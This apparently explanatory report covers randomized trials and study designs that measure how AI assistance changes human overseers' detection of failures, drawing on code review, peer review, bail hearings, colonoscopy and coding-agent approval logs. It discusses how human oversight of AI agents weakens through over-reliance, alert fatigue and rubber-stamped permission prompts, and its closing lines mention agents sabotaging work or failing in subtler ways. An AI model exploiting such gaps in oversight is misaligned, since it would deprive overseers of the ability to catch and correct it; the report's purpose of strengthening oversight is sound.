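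Two of the published examples show what the revisions could look like. In one, a reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The tool suggested two questions about adapting the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review. This made the review longer and more specific, but the reviewer may not have looked at the paper again. In the other, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model. When the tool flagged that the paper seemed to contain such results, the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

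Specific criticism is still useful to authors and might help the conference's organizers see which objections are serious. But explaining the same objections more clearly doesn't change an overseer's detection rate.

Researchers can measure detection by planting errors in papers and counting how many of them reviewers find. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) does this for AI reviewers, using errors that a model inserted into high-quality conference papers, and finds large differences between leading models. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, mentions a study that compared how many planted errors different reviewers found in reports of clinical trials. He accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks such tests have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where reviewers must also judge the importance of the work. The narrower task is an advantage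 for measuring oversight, because a reviewer either finds an error or misses it. An ICLR-style trial could use planted errors to compare reviewers with and without an assistant that did suggest new points.

### Risk scores at bail hearings

The Dane County trial randomized whether judges received an algorithm's advice about the decision itself. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend bail or release.

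In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the algorithm's scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Nobody but the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group. In both groups, the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job or family, none of which the algorithm used.

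The statistical papers analyse 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 24% of cases where the judge had. In most of these disagreements, the algorithm recommended bail and the judge chose release. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, judges frequently ignore such tools, which has limited the tools' effect on the use of bail and detention.

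### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Bail decisions have the missing-outcome, or selective labels, problem described earlier. Nobody sees how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Even the behavior of those who pay and go home is weak evidence, because they have money at stake.

Imai and colleagues published counts that show how randomization avoids part of this problem. The table uses arrest for any new crime as the outcome.

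| | Judge without scores (943 cases) | Judge with scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, behaviour without bail unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row contains the misses, which fell by 1.1 percentage points with the scores. The last row includes the false alarms, people given bail who would have stayed out of trouble without it, but they can't be counted directly. Because random assignment balances the two groups, a rise in the second row implies an equal fall in unnecessary bail. That row rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Together, the two changes amount to 1.7 points fewer errors with the scores. A rough 95% interval runs from 9 points fewer to 6 points more, so the difference could easily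 be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method and also adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, found no significant change either.

The same counts limit how much the detection rate, here the share of would-be offenders who were given bail, could have changed. At least 22.4% of people would have committed a new crime, since that many did, and at most 46.9%, since the other 53.1% were released and did not. Dividing the 1.1-point drop in misses by those two shares gives a rise in the detection rate of between 2 and 5 points, before allowing for chance. The same calculation could be used for commands that an overseer blocks, although someone may also be able to run a blocked command in a safe copy of the system and see what it does.

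The method assumes that the scores affected people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not hold. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, note that the recommendations also covered how closely to supervise people after release, which the statistical papers leave out. If judges with the scores ordered closer supervision for risky people, and this prevented some misconduct, the analysis would wrongly attribute the improvement to better bail decisions. The method also assumes that seeing the scores in one case does not affect the judge's later cases. Imai and colleagues tested this assumption, but Wang and Baiocchi say the test may be too weak.

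### What if the algorithm decided alone?

No group in the trial let the algorithm decide by itself, but staff calculated its recommendation for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out the best and worst it might have done. The comparison between the judge and the algorithm depends only on cases where they disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong.

The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 284 of the 943 cases without scores. In 195 of these, the judge released a person for whom the algorithm recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge required bail where the algorithm recommended release, so the outcome of release is unknown.

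In the version of the data that Imai and colleagues published, only 36 of the 705 people released without bail in this group were arrested for a violent crime. With violent crime as the outcome, the judges were therefore wrong about at most 36 of the 195, and the algorithm was wrong about at least 159. That is a difference of at least 123 errors in these cases. Even if the algorithm was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would have made at least 34 more errors than the judges.

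This simple argument works for violent crime because violent crime is rare. For other outcomes, the unknown cases can outweigh the known ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the group with scores. Judges who saw the scores released more of the people the algorithm would have released, and the outcomes of those releases help fill in the outcomes missing from the other group. With this method, the algorithm alone clearly ordered more unnecessary bail than the judges, while its rate of misses was generally not distinguishable from theirs.

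The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithm, whose recommendations reflect the risk of missed court dates and nonviolent crime as well as violent crime. The calculation counts any recommendation of bail as an error unless the person would have committed a violent crime. By that standard, releasing everyone would be much more accurate than either the judges or the algorithm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated how harmful an unnecessary bail order must be, compared with wrongly releasing someone, for the judge alone to be preferable to the algorithm alone. The threshold was 0.35 times as harmful for violent crime and 1.63 times as harmful for missed court dates. Below these thresholds, the data could not show which was better. The algorithm alone was not shown to be better at any ratio they tested.

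They also had Meta's Llama 3 decide the same cases. It ordered unnecessary bail more often than the judges and made more errors overall. But Llama 3 is an old model, and it saw only the information used to calculate the risk scores, without the police account or anything the lawyers said, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full case file.

### Decisions changed, outcomes did not

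The final report covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. The scores influenced decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released without bail when the judge had the scores and 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference arose because the judge ordered small amounts of bail more often with the scores.

Yet 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without them. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The Dane County results are consistent with *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

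Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well. People with high scores for missing court dates missed them only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail hardly changes what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave badly without bail but not with it. Among people with a score of 5, the scores moved about 13% of decisions from release to bail. If the changed decisions were no more likely than others to involve those 5%, fewer than one case in 100 would have turned out differently, an effect this trial would probably not have detected.

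The first explanation could apply to any overseer who gets weak advice, but the second applies much less to an overseer of AI agents, because stopping a dangerous command usually prevents the harm. A null result on final outcomes in a court therefore doesn't mean that better decisions would be equally useless in overseeing AI agents.

### What the trials left out

None of these trials could count the failures caught and missed, as MASAI counted cancers. Meta and ICLR could have made this possible by planting errors in some of the work, with safeguards to ensure they were removed afterwards. A court cannot create dangerous defendants as test cases, and it cannot release everyone to find out who would reoffend.

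| Trial | Assigned by chance | Measured | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI patches or none during code review | Review time and the share of patches that authors applied | Faults that reviewers caught or missed |
| ICLR 2025 | AI feedback or none on a draft review | Revisions, length of reviews and replies, scores, acceptance | Errors in the papers and whether reviewers found them |
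| Dane County | Risk scores or none at a bail hearing | Bail decisions, new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail | How people given cash bail would have behaved without it |

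## How overseers change over months of use

The trials in code review, peer review and courts mostly reported averages over their whole length. But overseers may work quite differently in their sixth month with a tool than in their first week, because they have learned which warnings to ignore or have stopped looking where the tool gives none. Most evidence on such changes is observational, and the best-known example, from colonoscopy, is again indirect.

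### Colonoscopy before and after AI

At the end of 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They were taking part in a randomized trial in which the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

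| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

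A randomized trial that compared days with and without the software would show a gain of about 3 points in the share of patients found to have adenomas. Yet even with the software on, that share was 3 points lower than before the software arrived (last row of the table). Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit because using it had made doctors worse at the unassisted colonoscopies that served as controls. That cannot explain the gain in the veterans' study, where the control facilities did not have the software.

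The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. The workload changed, for example. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. If busier doctors hurried, the detection rate would have fallen even if AI had no effect.

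Chance may also have exaggerated the decline. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would happen if luck had raised their earlier rates. About two-thirds of the overall decline came from five of the 19 doctors. It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, though such findings were too rare to rule out a change.

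### Lost skill or less effort

Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation for the doctors' decline than "deskilling", which suggests a lost ability, because the decline came so quickly. The doctors had performed an average of only 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each in the data analysed, which excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted much for other reasons in so short a time, given how experienced they were. The same argument counts against a loss of skill caused by AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest reduced attention themselves, writing that AI may leave clinicians less motivated and less focused.

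If the problem is attention, it might disappear once the AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
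|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, without adjustment for differences between patients. This interval excludes a drop as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, although the two studies measured different outcomes. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may fade after people stop using AI.

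This study had no control group either. The less experienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review cited earlier, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says more research is needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American.

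The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* recommends that people who work with AI practise regularly without it, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The Polish doctors had plenty of such practice, because they did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the software. If AI did cause the decline, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

### Approval logs and a developer survey

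The largest body of evidence on people who oversee AI agents comes from usage logs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's later figure, from August 2026, was 97%. If the two are comparable, the share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become careless, but the agent may also have improved and made fewer requests worth rejecting. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not accept everything by reflex. Plans may be easier to judge than shell commands.

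Prompt logs also leave out permission that users give in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users granted more autonomy but also interrupted the agent slightly more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

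Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands does have ground truth, and testers refused fewer of the commands late in a session. But this decline occurred within one session, not over months. Anthropic also does not report randomizing when the command appeared. If it appeared late mainly for testers who clicked through prompts quickly, some of the decline reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

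*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of one year. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. When agents asked permission to act, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or accessing the internet, without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, so those who were careful with code were not reliably careful when approving actions. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

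Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

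The respondents were volunteers and paid participants, not a random sample of developers. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had answered suspiciously fast. Each developer answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether developers had been more careful a year earlier.

Neither logs nor surveys can show whether the approvals were wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts contain dangerous commands and a user rejects 30 prompts. The approval rate is 97%, but the 30 rejected prompts may include all or none of the dangerous commands, so the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Approving an action without close review is a mistake only if the review would have found a problem. Researchers need ground truth to identify these mistakes. To tell whether the tool changed the overseer, they also need a comparison with similar people who have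 used it less.

### Four effects of assistance

Few randomized trials make that comparison. Only 51 of the 274 that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed addressed changes with continued use. The median trial had 89 participants who made 28 decisions each, and three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool first classified the trials, and a researcher who checked its work changed its answer on whether a trial addressed such changes for 36 trials.

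Wang and Baiocchi propose that trials measure four effects, each by comparing the results of two groups at the same point in time. The result might be the share of correct decisions or, for overseers, the detection rate.

| Effect | Symbol | First group | Minus the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τₜ | Assisted on every case so far | Never assisted |
| Immediate | δₜ | Assisted for the first time at t | Never assisted |
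| Habituation | Δₜ | Assisted on every case so far | Assisted for the first time at t |
| Skilling | λₜ | Assisted on every case until t, then unassisted | Never assisted |

(The habituation effect Δₜ is different from the simple difference in detection rate, Δ, defined earlier.)

Suppose a company randomly divides its overseers into four groups and measures their detection rates on day 60.

| Group | Detection rate on day 60 |
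|---|---|
| Never assisted | 70% |
| Assisted for the first time that day | 80% |
| Assisted every day since day 1 | 68% |
| Assisted until day 59, unassisted on day 60 | 64% |

People gain 10 points on their first day with the tool, which is the immediate effect. The habituation effect is 68 − 80 = −12 points, and together they give the global effect:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ = 10 − 12 = −2 points.

The sum always holds because the first-time users' score is added once and subtracted once. The skilling effect is 64 − 70 = −6 points, so people who lose the tool after two months of use do worse than people who never had it.

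The results of a one-day trial would favour adopting this tool, while those of a two-month trial that measured only the global effect would favour rejecting it. Measuring the early gain and the later decline separately gives a reason to keep the tool and try to stop the decline. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training, or offering assistance only on the cases where people are most likely to benefit from it. If the tool instead caused an early loss followed by improvement, they would have people practise with it before using it on real cases.

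The Polish results follow the same pattern. If the period before AI can stand in for doctors who never had it, the skilling effect was −6.0 points and the global effect was −3.1. Comparing days with and without the software showed a gain of 2.9 points. This corresponds to comparing the last two groups in the example, where the tool would appear to add 4 points although it actually subtracts 2.

Habituation is not the only reason that a tool's effect may change over time. Since nobody has a history with the tool on day 1, the change in the global effect since then is

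τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ.

The term in brackets is the change in how much the tool helps a first-time user. It shrinks if people become better at the work without help, which may be why quotations stopped helping the practised raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study. That kind of decline would not need to be reversed, and more training in using the tool would not reverse it.

Both over-reliance and alert fatigue can cause a negative habituation effect. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which is responsible. Researchers who have ground truth could also track the two catch rates from the formula for assisted detection. Growing over-reliance should lower b, the catch rate on failures that the tool misses, while alert fatigue should lower a, the catch rate on failures that it flags.

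### Why assigning single cases misleads

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomized individual decisions, so the same person usually handled both assisted and unassisted cases. This design is a problem if using the assistance changes people.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns assistance to half of each person's cases. Each person then uses the tool only half as much as they would after a full rollout, so their assisted decisions show only part of the habituation effect. The spillover described earlier may also affect their unassisted decisions. The difference between the two averages therefore does not equal the global effect. In the models that Wang and Baiocchi analyse, this bias grows as the trial runs longer, until it levels off.

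They work through three simple models of how people change. The following numbers are invented to illustrate them. A tool is right in 80% of cases. Without seeing its recommendation, people make the same decision as the tool 60% of the time, and when they first see the recommendation this rises to 70%. To begin with, they are equally likely to agree with the tool whether it is right or wrong, so

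accuracy = 0.8 × agreement + 0.2 × (1 − agreement).

That makes people right 56% of the time without the tool and 62% on first use, an immediate effect of 6 points.

When people grow over-reliant on the tool, they agree with it more often the more they have recently used it. Suppose assisting every case eventually raises agreement from 70% to 90%, and accuracy to 74%. In a trial that assists half of the cases, agreement rises only half as much, to 80%, and accuracy reaches 68%.

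With alert fatigue, people trust the tool less each time they see it make a mistake. If people who get assistance on every case eventually go back to agreeing with the tool 60% of the time, their accuracy returns to 56% and the tool no longer helps. People in the trial see half as many mistakes, so their agreement would fall only to 65%, and they would still be right 59% of the time.

With gradual calibration, people learn when to believe the tool. After using it on every case for a long time, they accept 80% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, and are right 72% of the time. In the trial they make only half of that change, accepting 75% of correct recommendations and 65% of wrong ones, and are right 67% of the time.

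| How people change | Effect on first use | Long-run effect, every case assisted | Effect found by a trial that assists half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | +6 | +18 | +12 |
| Alert fatigue | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Gradual calibration | +6 | +16 | +11 |

The trial makes the tool look useful in the one case where it ends up useless, and understates its benefit in the other two.

Growing over-reliance makes people more accurate in this model. They are as likely to disagree with the tool when it is right as when it is wrong, so they do better by copying it. A skilled overseer who is right 90% of the time alone and comes to copy the same tool would drift down towards the tool's 80%. A trial that assisted half of the cases would then understate the harm. All three models also assume that using the tool does not affect unassisted decisions. If it makes them worse, as it may have done in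 Poland, comparing assisted with unassisted decisions makes the tool look better than it is.

Over-reliance and calibration have similar overall effects in the table, but they differ in which decisions people change. Wang and Baiocchi use "yield" to mean that a person would have disagreed with the tool on their own but follows its recommendation after seeing it. In the over-reliance example, long-term users yield in 30% of cases, and 80% of those changes are right, the same share as on first use. In the calibration example, they yield in only 16% of cases, but every change is right. Researchers cannot observe yielding directly, but they can estimate how often it happens from the difference in agreement between groups, provided that seeing a recommendation never makes someone reject it when they would otherwise have agreed.

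### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, a trial needs people with different histories of tool use at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi call their solution a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it partway through, or start with it and lose it partway through. Different groups gain or lose the tool at different times, and a four-month version has eight groups in total.

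| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stop in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in month 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Start in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in month 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

Researchers can measure three effects in month 3. Comparing people who have just started using the tool with those who have not had it yet (the "never" and "start in month 4" groups) gives the effect of first use. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with those same two groups gives the skilling effect. Comparing people who have had the tool all along (the "always" and "stop in month 4" groups) with the new starters gives the habituation effect. A standard stepped wedge trial cannot measure the skilling effect because it staggers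 only when people start using the tool, and no one stops.

The drawback is that the estimates become less precise in later months. With 80 overseers split equally among the eight groups, all 80 contribute to the estimate of the global effect in month 1. By month 4, only the 20 people in the "always" and "never" groups do, so the interval around the estimate is about twice as wide as if all 80 had been in those two groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive an allocation that puts more people into these two groups, but in this example it would raise the number only from 20 to about 26.

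The skilling effect is even harder to measure. In month 4 of the equal split, the estimate comes from comparing 10 people with 10 others. If the standard deviation of detection rates across overseers is 10 points, the 95% interval would extend almost 9 points in each direction, so the 6-point loss in the earlier example could easily go unnoticed.

A biased design can therefore be the better choice for estimating the global effect in a small trial. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their total error, which combines bias and chance variation. When over-reliance grew over time, the stepped double wedge had the smaller error only in trials with enough people, and how many it needed depended on how strongly people changed.

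| Eventual rise in agreement with constant use | People needed for the stepped double wedge to do better |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 175 |
| 10 points | About 833 |
| 5 points | About 3,678 |

Under alert fatigue, it did better only when the fatigue was the strongest they tried and the trial had more than about 5,800 people. The median trial in their review had 89. A company that needs only the global effect would do better to give each overseer the tool either throughout or never, which avoids the bias and uses everyone's results. The stepped double wedge is worth using when the company also needs to know whether to retrain people or whether they could still manage if the tool failed.

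The design also requires that overseers do not influence one another. Colleagues who share tips about a tool would break this condition, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole teams or sites in that case, which requires many more people. Overseers also must not change their behaviour in anticipation of a switch. Someone who knows that they will lose the tool next month might start practising without it.

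Finally, the framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommended decision. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models meet neither assumption, because their answers depend on what the user writes and they can adapt to the user during a conversation. When overseer and tool adapt to each other, the four effects no longer describe how people respond to a fixed tool, and an update during the trial would add another change unrelated to habit.

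## Other sources of bias in trials of AI assistance

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about trials of language models. Several problems came up, including tools that change during a trial. Nearly all the trials compared people who had a model with people who did not, as a trial of AI assistance for overseers would, though few concerned oversight. Biology was the most common subject, and seven of the 16 studies looked at whether a model could help an attacker.

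### A tool that changes mid-trial

One team told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing an experiment. The model had previously run code and installed software when asked, and its name had not changed. Safety filters, system prompts and plugins can also change without notice.

Updating the AI tool during a trial can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a flagging tool adds 10 points to overseers' detection rate until an update halfway through the trial cuts the gain to 2. The trial would measure a gain of 6 points, which neither version produces. If every assisted overseer gets the update at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a tool that changed during the trial. If some overseers get the update earlier than others, the assisted group receives different treatments at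 the same time.

The obvious remedy is for the provider to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the trial. A trial of oversight has to keep both the assistant and the agent that people oversee unchanged, since a better agent would leave both groups with fewer or subtler failures to find.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

A drug company can usually keep its drug away from the control group, but an overseer in an AI trial can open a chatbot in another window. Suppose overseers catch 60% of failures without assistance and 70% with it. If 30% of the control group secretly use an equivalent tool, the control group's detection rate is

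0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63%,

and the true gain of 10 points appears as 7. Some people in the assisted group may also ignore their tool. If everyone who uses a tool gains equally,

measured effect = true effect × (1 − c − u),

where c is the share of the control group that uses such a tool and u is the share of the assisted group that does not. An effect diluted to 70% of its size takes about twice as many participants to detect.

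Dilution shrinks a tool's measured harm as well as its measured benefit. A tool that lowered detection by 10 points would appear to lower it by 7, so a company that only wants to show that its tool does no damage is helped when some of the control group uses the tool.

The interviewed researchers suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and scheduling the two groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Their admissions would give an estimate of c, and dividing the measured 7 points by 0.7 gives the true 10.

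Some researchers instead remove the rule-breakers from the data, which can make the bias worse. Suppose the 30% who break the rules are weaker overseers, who would catch 46% of failures unaided, while the rest would catch 66%. The average is still 60%, and assistance still adds 10 points for everyone. If the rule-breakers stay in the data, the measured gain is 7 points. If they are removed, the control group's rate is 66% and the assisted group's is 70%, so the measured gain is only 4 points.

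Sometimes the control group should have access to AI. If a company's reviewers already consult chatbots, the company wants to know how much a specialized assistant would add, and a trial whose control group has no chatbots would not measure this. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation in what control groups were allowed to use, from basic internet search to human experts, which makes the results of different trials hard to compare.

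### Expectations when nobody can be blinded

Overseers can see whether there is an AI verdict on the screen, so a trial can't hide which group they are in, as a drug trial can with a placebo. If they expect the tool to help, they may work harder to get something out of it, and the trial will overstate its value. They may also relax because they expect it to catch everything, in which case the trial will understate its value. People in the control group may lose interest, or try to prove that they can manage without the tool.

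Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can at least hide the group assignments from the people who score the outcomes and analyse the data. That prevents biased scoring, but participants may still behave differently because they know which group they are in. Giving both groups a tool helps with this problem. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, everyone saw verdicts from a supposed algorithm, and only its accuracy differed. A hospital or security team could hardly give half its staff useless warnings, but it could compare two serious tools.

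The effect of users' expectations is a bias only for some purposes. Researchers need to remove it if they want to know how good the model is, but it is part of what an employer gets by buying the tool, at least until the novelty wears off.

### Feeling helped

People can also keep mistaken expectations of an AI tool after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

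Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to current ones. The developers' mistaken belief is what matters for trial design. They recorded how long each task took, so they could report their time reasonably well. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without the tools, which nobody can observe. Overseers would have to make the same kind of guess to say whether an assistant helped them catch more failures.

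The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar mismatch on a larger scale. Most developers in a survey felt that AI had helped them, but activity logs showed that the time their code spent in review rose steeply.

Self-reports of thoroughness can be more informative than self-reports of confidence. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were almost as confident after missing a silent defect as after fixing one (averaging 4.12 and 4.30 out of 5 in the first round). But they rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 against 3.49), and they spent almost twice as long on those tasks. The thoroughness ratings tracked changes within a person but did not show which people were more thorough than others, so they would be a poor way to compare an assisted group with an unassisted one.

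### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its main problem was recruitment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

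Participants chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided issues that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

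The second trial estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Becker and colleagues think the true savings were probably larger, but they call the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Refusals and withheld tasks happen before random assignment, so the comparison is still fair for the developers and tasks that remain, but it leaves out those for which AI matters most. Dropping out after assignment is worse because it makes the two groups differ in more than AI use. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was not allowed, and one finished none of them.

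Reviewers who have used an AI assistant for a year may also be reluctant to join a trial that could assign them to work without it. If those who depend on it most decline, the trial would miss the people who gain most from it and perhaps also those who have stopped checking for themselves.

METR considered running shorter trials at higher pay, fixing the tasks so that participants cannot choose them, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option stops people from withholding tasks but gives them more reason to refuse the whole trial. A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people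 with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

A trial of oversight could compare two assistants in this way, and nobody would have to give up the help they are used to. It would show which assistant is better, but overseers might still do worse with either one than with no assistant.

### Uneven skill with AI

People who have never used a language model may get little from one at first but might get a lot six months later. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but in a small trial one group can end up with more of the skilled users by chance. The larger risk is that the participants differ from the people who will use the tool. If an assistant raises the detection rate by 12 percentage points for practised users and 2 for newcomers, the average gain would be 10 points in a trial where 80% of participants are practised, but only 4 in a workforce where 20% are.

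Researchers can measure skill beforehand, randomize separately within each skill level, and report the results for each level. Training everyone first also evens out differences in skill, but the results then apply only to employers who provide that training.

Skill at the underlying work may matter more for oversight than skill with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but a trial that balanced its groups only on experience with AI could leave out the more important factor.

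### The question tested and the decision to be made

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people perform with AI today, and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, when they had learned to use it better. A trial measures current performance, but a company deciding whether to release the model usually needs to know about later performance. In studies of misuse, this difference makes a model look safer than it may become.

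For oversight, the bias could go in either direction. Overseers may learn to use the assistant better or come to rely on it too much, and the agents they oversee may fail less often but in ways that are harder to detect. Trials also cover only some kinds of failure. A trial showing that an assistant helps reviewers find careless bugs doesn't show that they would also find sabotage.

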